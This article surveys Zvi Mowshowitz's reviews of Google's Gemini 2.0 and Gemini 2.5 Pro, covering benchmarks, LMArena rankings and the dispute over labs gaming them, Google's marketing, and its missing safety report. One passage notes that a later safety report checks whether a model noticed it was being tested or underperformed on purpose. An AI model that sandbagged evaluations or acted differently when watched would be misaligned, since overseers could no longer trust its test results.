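# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, early 2025

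## Zvi Mowshowitz and the Gemini models of early 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence. In his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, he reviews new AI models and covers AI safety and policy weekly. Between December 2024 and March 2025 he reviewed two generations of Gemini, Google's family of large language models. He judged the Gemini 2.0 models good for their size but badly explained. He named Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025, the leading model for reasoning, but in the same post he faulted Google for releasing it without any safety report.

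Mowshowitz earned a degree in mathematics, won tournaments as a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and worked as a trader before he began writing about COVID-19 in 2020. In a July 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said he was writing more than 10,000 words a week after replacing his weekly COVID posts with weekly AI posts. He wanted to offer a "one-stop shop" for people who would rather ignore the AI debate six days a week. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that by early 2024 he was spending six or seven hours on AI on an average day. He says on his newsletter's page that he usually publishes five posts a week. All are free, and a paid subscription buys nothing extra.

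KUNC's *Seminars at Steamboat* (2024) introduced him to Colorado radio listeners as an author and internet writer who covers AI, but he writes for a narrower audience. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that his intended readers can take in large amounts of dense material and pass it on. He hoped the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among them, and said he had at least one reader at each of the three main laboratories. He has long expected advanced AI to turn out badly unless people act to prevent it, and by spring 2025 he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*. That belief helps explain why he gives so much weight to a missing safety document in what is otherwise a product review.

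### How he reviews a model

*Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* opens with Mowshowitz's verdict ("SoTA" means state of the art, the best model available at a given time). It then reprints Google's announcement, discusses the documents Google had not published, goes through the benchmarks, quotes users' reactions, and ends with a few lines on how the release should change a reader's expectations. *The Second Gemini*, his December 2024 review of Gemini 2.0 Flash, has much the same structure, but it has no separate passage on safety documents and includes more of his own trials.

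Mowshowitz treats the developer's claims as a starting point and looks for what they leave out. In December he pointed out that Google's chart compared the new model only with Google's previous one, and only on tests Google had picked. He accepted the conclusion anyway because reports from elsewhere supported it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of very hard questions written by hundreds of subject experts. Scores are less comparable than they look. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories often test different things, and that two laboratories reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings. This is a good reason to look beyond the developer's figures to what Mowshowitz calls "Other People's Benchmarks".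 For Gemini 2.5 Pro he collected results from Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, from LiveBench, and from hobbyists' tests, such as a harder version of the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections. The developer neither chooses nor runs these tests. He had told readers to watch out for selection in Google's own results, though the scores seemed very strong to him. Outside results can also mislead, because someone chooses which ones to pass on.

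LMArena, or the Arena, is a public website where a user types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site has no answer key and ranks models by these votes in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess. If one model stands *d* points above another, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points means about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Kavukcuoglu (2025) writes in *Gemini 2.5*, Google's announcement of the model, that the leaderboard "measures human preferences", and people may prefer an answer for its style as well as for being right.

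Mowshowitz then turns to the reaction thread, for which he asks his followers what they think of a new model and prints their replies, roughly sorted from positive to negative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro he printed replies from more than two dozen people and said he had done very little selection; one man's comment appears twice. The replies cover uses that no benchmark tests. One programmer reported that the model found errors in his tests, without any hint from him, by comparing them with a technical standard he had not supplied. But the respondents are volunteers who follow a writer on AI, each tried something different, and nobody scored the results on a common scale, so the thread is better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it.

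Three kinds of document matter for the safety part of a review. A model card is a developer's short description of a model, its limits and its safety testing. A system card is the longer safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with a new model. A technical report is a paper-length account of a whole model family, and Google publishes one per family. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how much a full safety report covers today. It has chapters on the safeguards in and around the model, on its possible misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and on testing by outsiders. It also has a heading for whether the model noticed that it was being tested or underperformed on purpose. Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini 2.5 Pro when Mowshowitz reviewed it. Such documents have since taken up more of his reviews.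 In April 2026 he covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in three posts, and the first dealt with the model card alone.

In a short closing passage on expectations, Mowshowitz wrote that several recent releases before Gemini 2.5 Pro had made it more plausible that progress was stalling, and that Google had looked like a company that could build good small models but had trouble with large ones. He took the new model as evidence against both ideas. Much as a forecaster would, he considered what he had believed the week before and how far the release should change his view.

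These posts consist mostly of quotations from other people. The policy writer Dean Ball called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first model he had used that was consistently better than o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive offering. Mowshowitz presented this as a strong endorsement from a good source, but his own recommendation was more limited. He said to use Gemini "for now" for reasoning or "raw intelligence". A commentator he quoted suggested that Google had broken a public promise by publishing no safety report, while Mowshowitz himself, in that post, accused Google of "operational incompetence".

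Mowshowitz says that he corrects typos, condenses passages and moves paragraph breaks in the material he quotes, usually without marking the change, and he advises readers to check the original where it matters. He also says that he works too fast to fact-check everything and often corrects posts after the email has gone out. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that "the posts are canon", meaning that his considered views are in the posts rather than in his spoken remarks.

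### The releases, December 2024 to March 2025

Google brought out the models in four steps.

- 11 December 2024: Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model that takes images and sound as well as text. The programmer Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, relayed Google's claim that it was more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the company's previous best, and twice as fast. By the index in Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)* it ranked second among the 94 models that the research group tracked at the time.
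- 19 December 2024: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, Google's first reasoning model. Google updated it on 21 January 2025.
- 5 February 2025: general availability of Gemini 2.0 Flash, together with two new models, the cheaper Flash-Lite and the stronger Pro Experimental. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.0*, announced all three to developers.
- 25 March 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, the first model of the next generation, and another reasoning model. Kavukcuoglu attributed its gains to a much better base model combined with better training afterwards.

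The model names are confusing to anyone outside the field. The journalist Lee (2025) explained one of them in *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1*. "Gemini 2.0" is the family, "Flash" means a small model in it, and "Pro" means a larger and more capable one. "Thinking" is Google's word for reasoning.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and build its answer on them. Albergotti (2024), in *Google unveils its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model*, traced the technique to OpenAI's o1. The extra text, which can be long, takes time and computing power. When Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*, gave Google's new model a harder variant of the riddle about ferrying a goat, a lettuce and a wolf across a river, it produced 2,277 tokens, the word fragments in which such models write. He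 also gave it a picture of a circle of radius 3 with the right-angled corner of a triangle at its centre, and asked for the area of their overlap. The model had to work out from the right angle that the overlap was a quarter of the circle, then take a quarter of π × 3². It correctly answered 9π/4. Written working helps most on problems like this, where the answer depends on getting an earlier step right.

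"Experimental" is Google's label for a model that the public can use before Google declares it generally available. When 2.0 Flash became generally available in February, Google told developers that they could use it in production applications, and the release came with higher rate limits, the caps on how many requests a customer may send. Flash-Lite appeared in "public preview", a stage between experimental and generally available. Google uses experimental models to collect feedback, and it said that comments on an earlier trial version had shaped 2.0 Pro.

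The "experimental" label came to mean less with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone could try the model in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, and paying subscribers had it in the Gemini app from the first day. Logan Kilpatrick, who manages the developer products, described it as the first experimental model to come with higher rate limits and billing. Mowshowitz called this "a rather widespread release" for something marked experimental, and he did not accept the label as a reason for having no system card.

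### The rivals

Mowshowitz compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with half a dozen models, most of them only weeks old. Three were from OpenAI. Its o1, from autumn 2024, made reasoning models a product category, and a stronger version, o1-pro, came with a $200-a-month subscription. The smaller, cheaper o3-mini followed in January 2025; "o3-mini-high" is the same model set to reason for longer. GPT-4.5, from February, was a very large conventional model, which answers without a chain of thought. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released r1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, in January. In February, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or reason first, and Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which also has a reasoning mode.

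In the March post, Mowshowitz wrote that he never used r1 and used Grok only for real-time reactions from Twitter, so the post's comparisons of Gemini with those two models come from benchmarks and from the people he quotes. He did use Claude. In December he had written in *The Second Gemini* that he would never choose Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Sonnet if he had both available, and in March he still recommended Claude for conversation and for coding that "isn't especially tricky".

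## Gemini 2.0: good for their size, badly explained

Mowshowitz admired Gemini 2.0's performance for its size and price, but he usually used another model when cost did not matter.

In *The Second Gemini*, Mowshowitz preferred Claude Sonnet but wrote that 2.0 Flash was doing "a remarkably good impression" of much larger and more expensive models and opened up many new uses. The two views are compatible. Someone who asks a chatbot a few dozen questions a day pays a flat subscription, if anything, and wants the best answer, while a company that runs every customer email through a model pays for each token and may prefer a slightly worse answer at a small fraction of the price.

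The fraction was very small. Willison gives Google's price for 2.0 Flash, and Mowshowitz gives the January 2025 prices of three rivals in *On DeepSeek's r1*.

| Model | A million input tokens | A million output tokens | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek r1 | about $0.55 | about $2.19 | about $2.74 |
| Claude Sonnet | $3 | $15 | $18 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15 | $60 | $75 |

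At these rates, Sonnet cost 36 times as much as Flash for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and customers pay for the tokens a reasoning model uses to reason. On PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles, Sonnet did badly but cost a fifth as much as r1, despite its higher price per token. Mowshowitz presumed that Sonnet had written far fewer tokens.

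Google had not announced a price when Mowshowitz wrote his December review, so he judged Flash mainly on size and speed. He called its Arena score "super impressive" for such a small, fast model and considered its built-in tool use an important advantage over o1. Flash also shared the top of a "hallucination leaderboard", which ranks models by how often they make things up. That result impressed him less, because Claude's rate there was 4.6% and its errors did not bother him.

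In *AI #102*, a weekly roundup from February, Mowshowitz named 2.0 Flash the best low-cost model without reasoning and Claude Sonnet the best high-cost one. He also quoted a developer called Sully, who thought Gemini 2.0 was the best non-reasoning model for everything except coding. Sully had wanted to move all his work to it, but he was using o3-mini instead and could not understand why Google had kept Gemini 2.0 experimental for more than six weeks.

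### Deep Research

Google's Deep Research, which Mowshowitz covered in the same December review, takes a question, draws up a research plan, reads dozens of websites over several minutes and compiles a report. He called it "a fantastic idea", but when he tried it, it copied benchmark scores wrongly and kept ranking a score of 40.4% above one of 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The finished reports also did not seem to him to follow the research plan very well.

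His larger complaint was imprecision. When he asked a specific question, he got a general report on a related subject, which he called "the report you vaguely asked for". Pointing out mistakes did not help much.

Dean Ball, the policy writer, was delighted with Deep Research. Within minutes it gave him a report on natural gas generation drawn from about 100 websites. He also tested it on a question he had already researched himself, rated the result at about 85%, and said no other model could have come close. He noticed no factual errors, but on some parts of the question it missed what he wanted. Mowshowitz had found the same defect, but it mattered less to Ball, who often has to survey all fifty states and needs breadth. Mowshowitz agreed that Deep Research suited this kind of work, though he still could not see why Ball was so enthusiastic. The two had different experiences with accuracy,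 and a handful of trials is too few to show how often the reports are wrong.

Mowshowitz suggested treating the reports as almost free. A user could order many, skim them and throw most away, or use the list of websites as search results. To find one fact in a long report, the user could give the report to Claude and ask.

In early February OpenAI launched its own Deep Research. In *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*, Mowshowitz recommended OpenAI's version for questions worth one of a subscriber's limited slots, though he had not yet examined it properly. He kept Google's for compiling data from many websites when the task did not need much intelligence. Even in that role, Google's version had competition from o3-mini-high with web search. Ball, quoted in the same post, had asked o3-mini-high for a short brief on a subject he knew well, and it did at least as well as Google's Deep Research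 in about a tenth of the time.

### Flash Thinking and 2.0 Pro

In January, Mowshowitz focused mostly on DeepSeek and said little about Flash Thinking, Google's first reasoning model. *On DeepSeek's r1* compares r1 with o1, o1-pro and Claude but not Gemini, although Flash Thinking had been available for a month.

The Arena then ranked Flash Thinking above r1. Mowshowitz responded "um, no" in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, and called the Arena a bad metric, though still "not nothing", because of this ranking. A month earlier he had cited the Arena in favour of 2.0 Flash, so his trust in it depended partly on whether its rankings matched his own experience. He acknowledged this, writing that he would have changed his mind about the Arena if it had ranked another open model above r1.

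His opinion of Flash Thinking rose in the first week of February. In his guide to choosing a model, he recommended it only for questions that came with more text than the other reasoning models could take in at once. Later that week, in *AI #102*, he wrote that he used o3-mini-high and Flash Thinking, which Google was offering free, for all his reasoning work. He also suspected that a chart of price against capability by the forecaster Peter Wildeford was unfair to Gemini, which he placed below r1 but not as far below as the chart implied. Still, the models he named as the best for reasoning in the same roundup were all OpenAI's.

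Other reviewers also disagreed on the order. According to the headline of DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Thinks Faster*, the January version of Flash Thinking outperformed r1. The research firm SemiAnalysis considered the two models equal and Google's far cheaper. Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's R1 model is almost as good as OpenAI's o1*, put r1 just short of o1 and wrote that the December version of Flash Thinking "wasn't quite as good as o1". Mowshowitz understood Lee to rate r1 and Flash Thinking about equal, and called this impressive for r1 and even more impressive for Gemini. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, however, reported an early consensus that on many tasks, r1's reasoning put it well ahead of every model except o1 and o3. Some of these reviewers may have had different versions in mind, because Google updated Flash Thinking the day after DeepSeek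 released r1.

Mowshowitz paid less attention to 2.0 Pro. In *AI #102* he noted that it could take in two million tokens at once, search Google and run code, but he gave no opinion of its quality. The closest he came to a verdict was in December, when he wrote that the trial version, Gemini-1206, seemed "solid". He wasn't tempted to explore it, though, and didn't expect it to beat some combination of o1, GPT-4o with web search, Claude Sonnet and the AI search engine Perplexity on any task.

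### "Google Fails Marketing Forever"

Mowshowitz first complained about Google's publicity in *The Second Gemini*, in a section headed "Do Not Trust the Marketing Department", by which he meant that the department could not be trusted to do its job. He wrote that Google had been "bizarrely bad" at explaining what it was offering, and that the only way to find out was to experiment. He looked for the company's own description and found a note by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that told him almost nothing. He rejected in advance the excuse that OpenAI had got there first and that people now said "ChatGPT" for any chatbot. The announcements also covered a web-browsing agent, Mariner, and a coding agent, Jules, neither of which he could try.

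The clearest example came in January, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek was the first to let users see a model's chain of thought. Mowshowitz corrected him in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, writing that Flash Thinking had done so weeks earlier and that Google had "utterly failed to spread the word". Lee had already called Flash Thinking's release one of December's "most underrated announcements". Amodei runs a direct competitor, so if he had missed this feature, few ordinary users can have known about it.

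In late March the complaint became a regular heading in Mowshowitz's weekly roundup, "Google Fails Marketing Forever". He said he had created the heading before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, then moved it to the top of that week's post in the hope that someone would care. He considered the new model the best available, and more than 90% of the reactions he had collected were positive, but nobody seemed to bring it up unless he asked. He joked that he seemed to be Google's marketing department. That week OpenAI had given GPT-4o an image generator, and users were busy redrawing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films.

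His evidence for the neglect was the talk among people he follows, which is a small and unusual sample. Google was also not the only company to lose out. In the same roundup, he complained that hardly anyone, including Anthropic, was treating Claude's new web search as the large improvement he thought it was. Part of that week's silence was due to a popular rival product, and the record since December supports his charge better. He also mentioned that people found Gemini no fun, a problem that advertising could not fix.

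Two of his readers disagreed about whether this was surprising. One thought it telling that a company that makes its money from marketing was so mediocre at marketing its own products. The other replied that Google sells advertising space but doesn't write the ads.

### Gemma 3 and the reaction to r1

Gemma is Google's family of open models, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machine. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 without a reasoning version. Mowshowitz thought the company should have built one and called it "g1", following o1 and r1, and he described the omission as "plausibly a national security issue". He wrote that people still believed r1, a Chinese model, was ahead in some sense, and that this belief was causing widespread and unnecessary adoption of r1, as well as widespread and unnecessary alarm.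 An open American equivalent would have given people an alternative to r1 and less reason for alarm.

The alarm had worried Mowshowitz since January. He compared it with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. He wrote in *DeepSeek* that the biggest danger was a race to beat China in which the United States gave up trying to make advanced AI safe. There were real signs of this. President Trump had called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call, and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a law to end American cooperation with China on AI.

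Google could have made g1 cheaply. *AI #102* cites Epoch AI's estimate that turning DeepSeek's base model, v3, into r1 took about $1 million of computing. Mowshowitz suggested g1 even though he regards the open release of powerful models as dangerous because nobody can take the weights back. He had argued in *On DeepSeek's r1* that releasing a base model in effect releases its reasoning version too, since others can convert it so cheaply. By that argument, g1 would have added little risk because Google had already accepted most of it when it published Gemma 3.

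Gemma 3 arrived too late to affect the first reaction to r1. Flash Thinking, which came out a month before r1, is a better test of what publicity could have done. Mowshowitz's first reasons for why DeepSeek's app topped the iPhone chart were that it was free, had no ads, ran a very good model and showed its chain of thought. Google could have advertised Flash Thinking on much the same grounds. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes on AI, thought r1 was the first reasoning model for many people accustomed to weak free models. With better publicity, some of them would have discovered reasoning models in December, through an American company.

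They would also have needed an easy way to use it. DeepSeek offered r1 free in a phone app in January, while Mowshowitz lists the free version of Flash Thinking in the Gemini app among the upgrades in his early February roundup, after the panic. Google already had an audience, since the Gemini app had entered the top ten in its first week. Offering those users the model a month sooner might have helped more than any advertisement.

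But much of the reaction was to things that Flash Thinking could not have matched. DeepSeek was Chinese, it gave its model away, and it was said to have caught up with the Americans for about $5.5 million. Mowshowitz repeatedly pointed out that this figure covered only the computing for v3's final training run. A television comedy show whose host had never used ChatGPT later repeated the story anyway. Investors had not reacted to the release of v3 or r1, but when the app topped the chart, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value in a day, more than $500 billion. Lee doubted that DeepSeek caused the fall. If it did, news of another closed model from Google would hardly have reassured people who had just heard that China could do without expensive chips.

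Better publicity would therefore probably have reduced surprise among users and commentators, but had much less effect on investors and politicians. The case for g1 is somewhat stronger, because it would have matched r1 in openness as well as reasoning, and because Mowshowitz was writing about the alarm that remained in March. But that alarm may have been fading anyway. DeepSeek released an improved r1 in May 2025, and Mowshowitz titled his post about it "DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment".

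## In what sense Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model

Mowshowitz had liked the Gemini 2.0 models mostly for their price, but he recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro for its ability at certain tasks. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, he told readers to use it, for now, if they mainly wanted reasoning or raw intelligence. He recommended Claude for companionship, flexibility, fun, and coding that isn't especially tricky, and GPT-4o for pictures.

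Later in the same post, while complaining about the missing system card, he called the model "very, very clearly state of the art across the board", but his own recommendations were narrower. "Best" can mean having the answers people prefer, scoring highest on tests, or being the most useful in daily work, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was firmer on some of these than others.

### What voters preferred

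Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the Arena by about 40 points. A lead of that size gives it an expected 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)), or about 56%, of the votes against the runner-up. Most people who compared the two models on only a handful of questions would not notice the difference.

Mowshowitz wrote that Gemini "blows the competition away", which is fair by the Arena's usual standards. In Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI*, the researcher Nathan Lambert noted that a new leader is normally barely ahead. He ranked this as the second-biggest jump at the top in the Arena's history, after the one when GPT-4 Turbo overtook Claude 1.

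Three weeks later the lead was slightly smaller. Willison (2025) reproduced the top of the table on 17 April.

| Model | Arena score | 95% confidence interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1439 | 1434–1446 | 9,013 |
| ChatGPT-4o (March version) | 1407 | 1401–1413 | 8,261 |
| Grok 3 | 1402 | 1399–1407 | 14,849 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 1392–1403 | 14,520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1392 | 1379–1402 | 3,325 |

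A lead of 32 points means winning about 55% of head-to-head votes. The intervals for the top two models do not overlap, so Gemini's first place was probably not due to chance in who voted. The other four models were so close that the site ranked them joint second. None of OpenAI's reasoning models appears here, and the runner-up was a conventional chat model, so a high place on the Arena is weak evidence of reasoning ability.

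On the site's WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that the models build, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first and Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind in second place. That fits Mowshowitz's advice to use Claude for ordinary coding. Google released an updated 2.5 Pro on 6 May, and it took first place there too, as Willison (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*.

### How far to trust the Arena

The Arena ranks language models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games. The method gives each language model a strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, whereas a simple count of wins would overrate a model that had faced weak opponents. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly. But it assumes that the votes are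 a fair sample of each model's results.

Five weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena often broke this assumption. The study covered two million contests among 243 models and found that some companies could try several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best one's score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, mostly Gemini models, between January and March 2025.

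This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so if a company tests several versions and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be higher than if it had tested any one of them alone. Singh and colleagues tried this by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097.

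Their other complaint was that companies can train on the questions users type into the site, and Google's models had taken part in enough contests to receive an estimated 19.2% of them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, and they acknowledged their part in it.

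LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies differed by less than the margin of error, that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. It also replied that the researchers' simulation, in which private testing added 100 points, depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. LMArena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users vote. The simulation is a weak part of the paper, which gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

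Willison was disappointed by an earlier reply on Twitter, in which LMArena skipped what he considered the most interesting point, that companies can quietly withdraw the scores of the versions that lose. In its longer response, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, so the promise would not have covered Google, which tested ten.

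Luck probably explains little of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. By LMArena's estimate, even 50 private tests would account for only about a quarter of the 40 points, and the model was still 32 points ahead after 9,013 votes. But if a company tests private versions that differ in style and picks the one voters like best, that advantage lasts however many people vote. Meta took this furthest in April with Llama 4, and LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison 2025). We cannot tell from the number of private tests whether Google did anything similar.

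Mowshowitz sided with the critics. In *AI #114: Liars, Sycophants and Cheaters*, his roundup from around the time of the paper, he wrote that OpenAI and Google were actively gaming the Arena and that Meta was doing so in a more extreme form. He introduced that week's rankings with "for what they are still worth". He had already called the Arena a bad metric in January, but in March he still put it first among the outside results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

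Mowshowitz did have a reason to take the March Arena result seriously. He thought Gemini scolded its users and was no fun, so it must be very capable to have won anyway. This argument assumes that voters marked Gemini down for style. But in Google's announcement, Kavukcuoglu said the Arena score reflected "high-quality style" as well as capability. If Google was right, the lead may have overstated how much better the model reasoned.

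### What the tests measured

Tests with fixed answers don't depend on taste. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 18.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, the best result for a model working without tools such as web search. The exam consists of very hard questions from subject experts, so it tests knowledge as well as reasoning. Gemini also ranked first on Scale AI's leaderboard for this exam and for VISTA, a test of image understanding. It tied for first in tool use and in long conversations, and for third on a set of puzzles.

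Google was more modest about programming. It reported a score of 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in existing software, but did not claim this was the best score. Looking at Google's results, Mowshowitz remarked that Claude 3.7 "really is a monster for coding".

The result that fits worst with Mowshowitz's verdict comes from Connections, the *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts words into groups with a hidden link. It tests whether a model can consider several meanings of a word and reject a tempting but wrong group. On Lech Mazur's harder version, which adds extra words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.1. That was more than twice the 23.1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but lower than three OpenAI reasoning models: o3-mini-high (61.4), o1 on its medium setting (70.8) and o1-pro (82.3). Mowshowitz nevertheless recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro for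 reasoning, and Dean Ball had found it consistently better than o1-pro in his own use.

Mowshowitz's answer was that Gemini's score was excellent given its speed and cost, though he conceded that the extra work o1-pro did mattered here. Gemini was much cheaper even than plain o1. When Google began charging developers for Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April, the price for prompts of ordinary length was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a twelfth and a sixth of o1's January prices. Willison typed "hi" and paid for 623 output tokens, 613 of them for reasoning, but the exchange cost less than a cent.

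Gemini did better on WeirdML, where a model must write code to solve six unusual machine-learning problems. Håvard Ihle, who runs the test, ranked it first and was struck by its reliability. Its runs failed 9% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, although both models typically wrote programs of about 320 lines. That difference may matter more than the ranking to someone who wants a working program without repeated attempts. The result is also some evidence against the advice to prefer Claude for coding, but these problems are closer to the tricky kind for which Mowshowitz recommended Gemini.

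Gemini 2.5 Pro got a mediocre result on Mazur's creative writing benchmark. It was strongest on tests with right or wrong answers, though not on all of them.

### What users found

Mowshowitz wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had received the most strongly positive feedback he had seen in any reaction thread. He was most impressed by how many people said it was the first model to manage some task of theirs. Maxime Fournes gave it about 50 pages of rough notes on strategy, asked for a structured framework, and thought he could not have done better himself. Ryan Moulton, who periodically asks models to write a letter pitching his book to publishers, got the first one he would not have been too embarrassed to send.

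Praise of this kind is biased toward new models, because people try each one on tasks that earlier models failed and count any success as progress, while few recheck the tasks that earlier models handled. For example, a poster named QC was pleased that Gemini solved an abstract algebra problem that o3-mini-high still got wrong, but then found that Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 could now solve it too. Mowshowitz pointed out that there was also a bias against Gemini, because many users had given Claude and ChatGPT standing instructions on how to answer them but had not yet done so for Gemini.

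John Wittle repeated an old test, asking for a paragraph about Santa Claus without the letter "e". Models had been able to do this since o3-mini, but Gemini's paragraph contained one "e". Its displayed reasoning was badly mistaken in a way he had not seen in earlier failures. Mowshowitz treated this as an unfortunate accident.

Other failures are harder to dismiss. Jackson Newhouse asked the model to prove a theorem from an introductory algebra course. It got further than any other reasoning model he had tried and was on exactly the right path through its eighth lemma (a smaller result that a proof builds on). The ninth lemma was false, and the model made up a proof of it. Another user, The Feather, asked for a story and got one in which a luxury watchmaker's representative had to consult the firm's "astrophysicist consultants". When The Feather objected, Gemini insisted that a watchmaker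 would have astrophysicists on its staff. A reader of the post showed Gemini a web-server instruction with a serious syntax error. Gemini explained what the instruction did, said it was correct, and found the error only when he told it to check again closely. Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 had also missed the error.

In each of these cases the answer looked finished, and it took someone who knew the subject to see the mistake. "Raw intelligence" is therefore less useful to someone who can't check the result. A student may hand in all nine lemmas when a mathematician could have thrown out the bad one.

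The reports are more convincing where the work is easy to check. The day after the release, Willison gave the model the source code of his blog and asked how to add a new type of post. It produced a 13-step plan, and he finished the job in about 45 minutes, with changes to 18 files. He also described a test by Derek Willis, who collects political fundraising emails and asks models to identify the committee behind each one. On routine work like this, Gemini 2.5 Pro led by only a few points. Across 1,000 emails, it was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the older and much cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash and 90.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

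People in the thread disagreed about how good Gemini was at coding. Several preferred it, and McKay Wrigley, whom Mowshowitz described as his "optimist in residence", called it easily the best model for code. Dominik Lukes still found Claude better at building web apps in one attempt, and another user complained that Gemini overcomplicated its solutions. There was less disagreement about what Gemini was like to talk to. Lambert found it bland next to GPT-4.5 and Claude, and slow in conversation because it reasoned before every reply, even to basic questions. He thought chat was the wrong way to judge it and that neither fault would matter in an agent working in the background.

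### Progress and Google's large models

Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and the cost of running o3 had raised doubts about AI progress, but Mowshowitz took the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence that it had not stalled. Lambert reached a similar conclusion from all of that spring's releases, arguing that so many companies could not have taken turns in the lead if progress were very hard to find. Lambert's argument is stronger because it does not depend on a single model.

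Mowshowitz's other conclusion, that Google could succeed "on the high end", fits the results if "high end" refers to the model's quality. The results are weaker evidence about its size, which Google had not disclosed. Lambert thought it was a big model, but wrote that without a price it was hard to make even an informed guess about whether it was as huge as GPT-4.5. Google later priced it about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

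### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released the full version of o3 in mid-April, about three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz wrote that he expected to use o3 for most of his chatbot queries until the next major update. His main reason was that o3 could search the web, run code and examine images in the middle of its reasoning, without being told when to. He kept Gemini for very large files and videos, and for hard reasoning when he was confident he would not need tools.

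That last exception preserves much of the March verdict. Mowshowitz quoted the AI researcher known as Davidad, who thought o3 was the best system for combining thinking, coding and searching, but not the best model at thinking itself. The mathematician Daniel Litt tried o3 on high-level problems and found it excellent when the right tools were available, but without them it disappointed him and made a lot up. Mowshowitz concluded that Gemini would probably be better in those cases. Price also mattered less to Mowshowitz than it would to many readers, since he already paid OpenAI $200 a month and extra questions cost him nothing.

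The test results moved partly towards OpenAI. o3 took first place from Gemini on Scale AI's version of Humanity's Last Exam and led in long conversations and puzzles, while Gemini kept its lead on images. On WeirdML, o3 and the smaller o4-mini did best on the hardest problems, but Gemini was more reliable on the easier ones and slightly better on average. Arena voters still ranked Gemini first and o3 second. They marked o3 down for creative writing, following instructions and, to Mowshowitz's surprise, longer questions.

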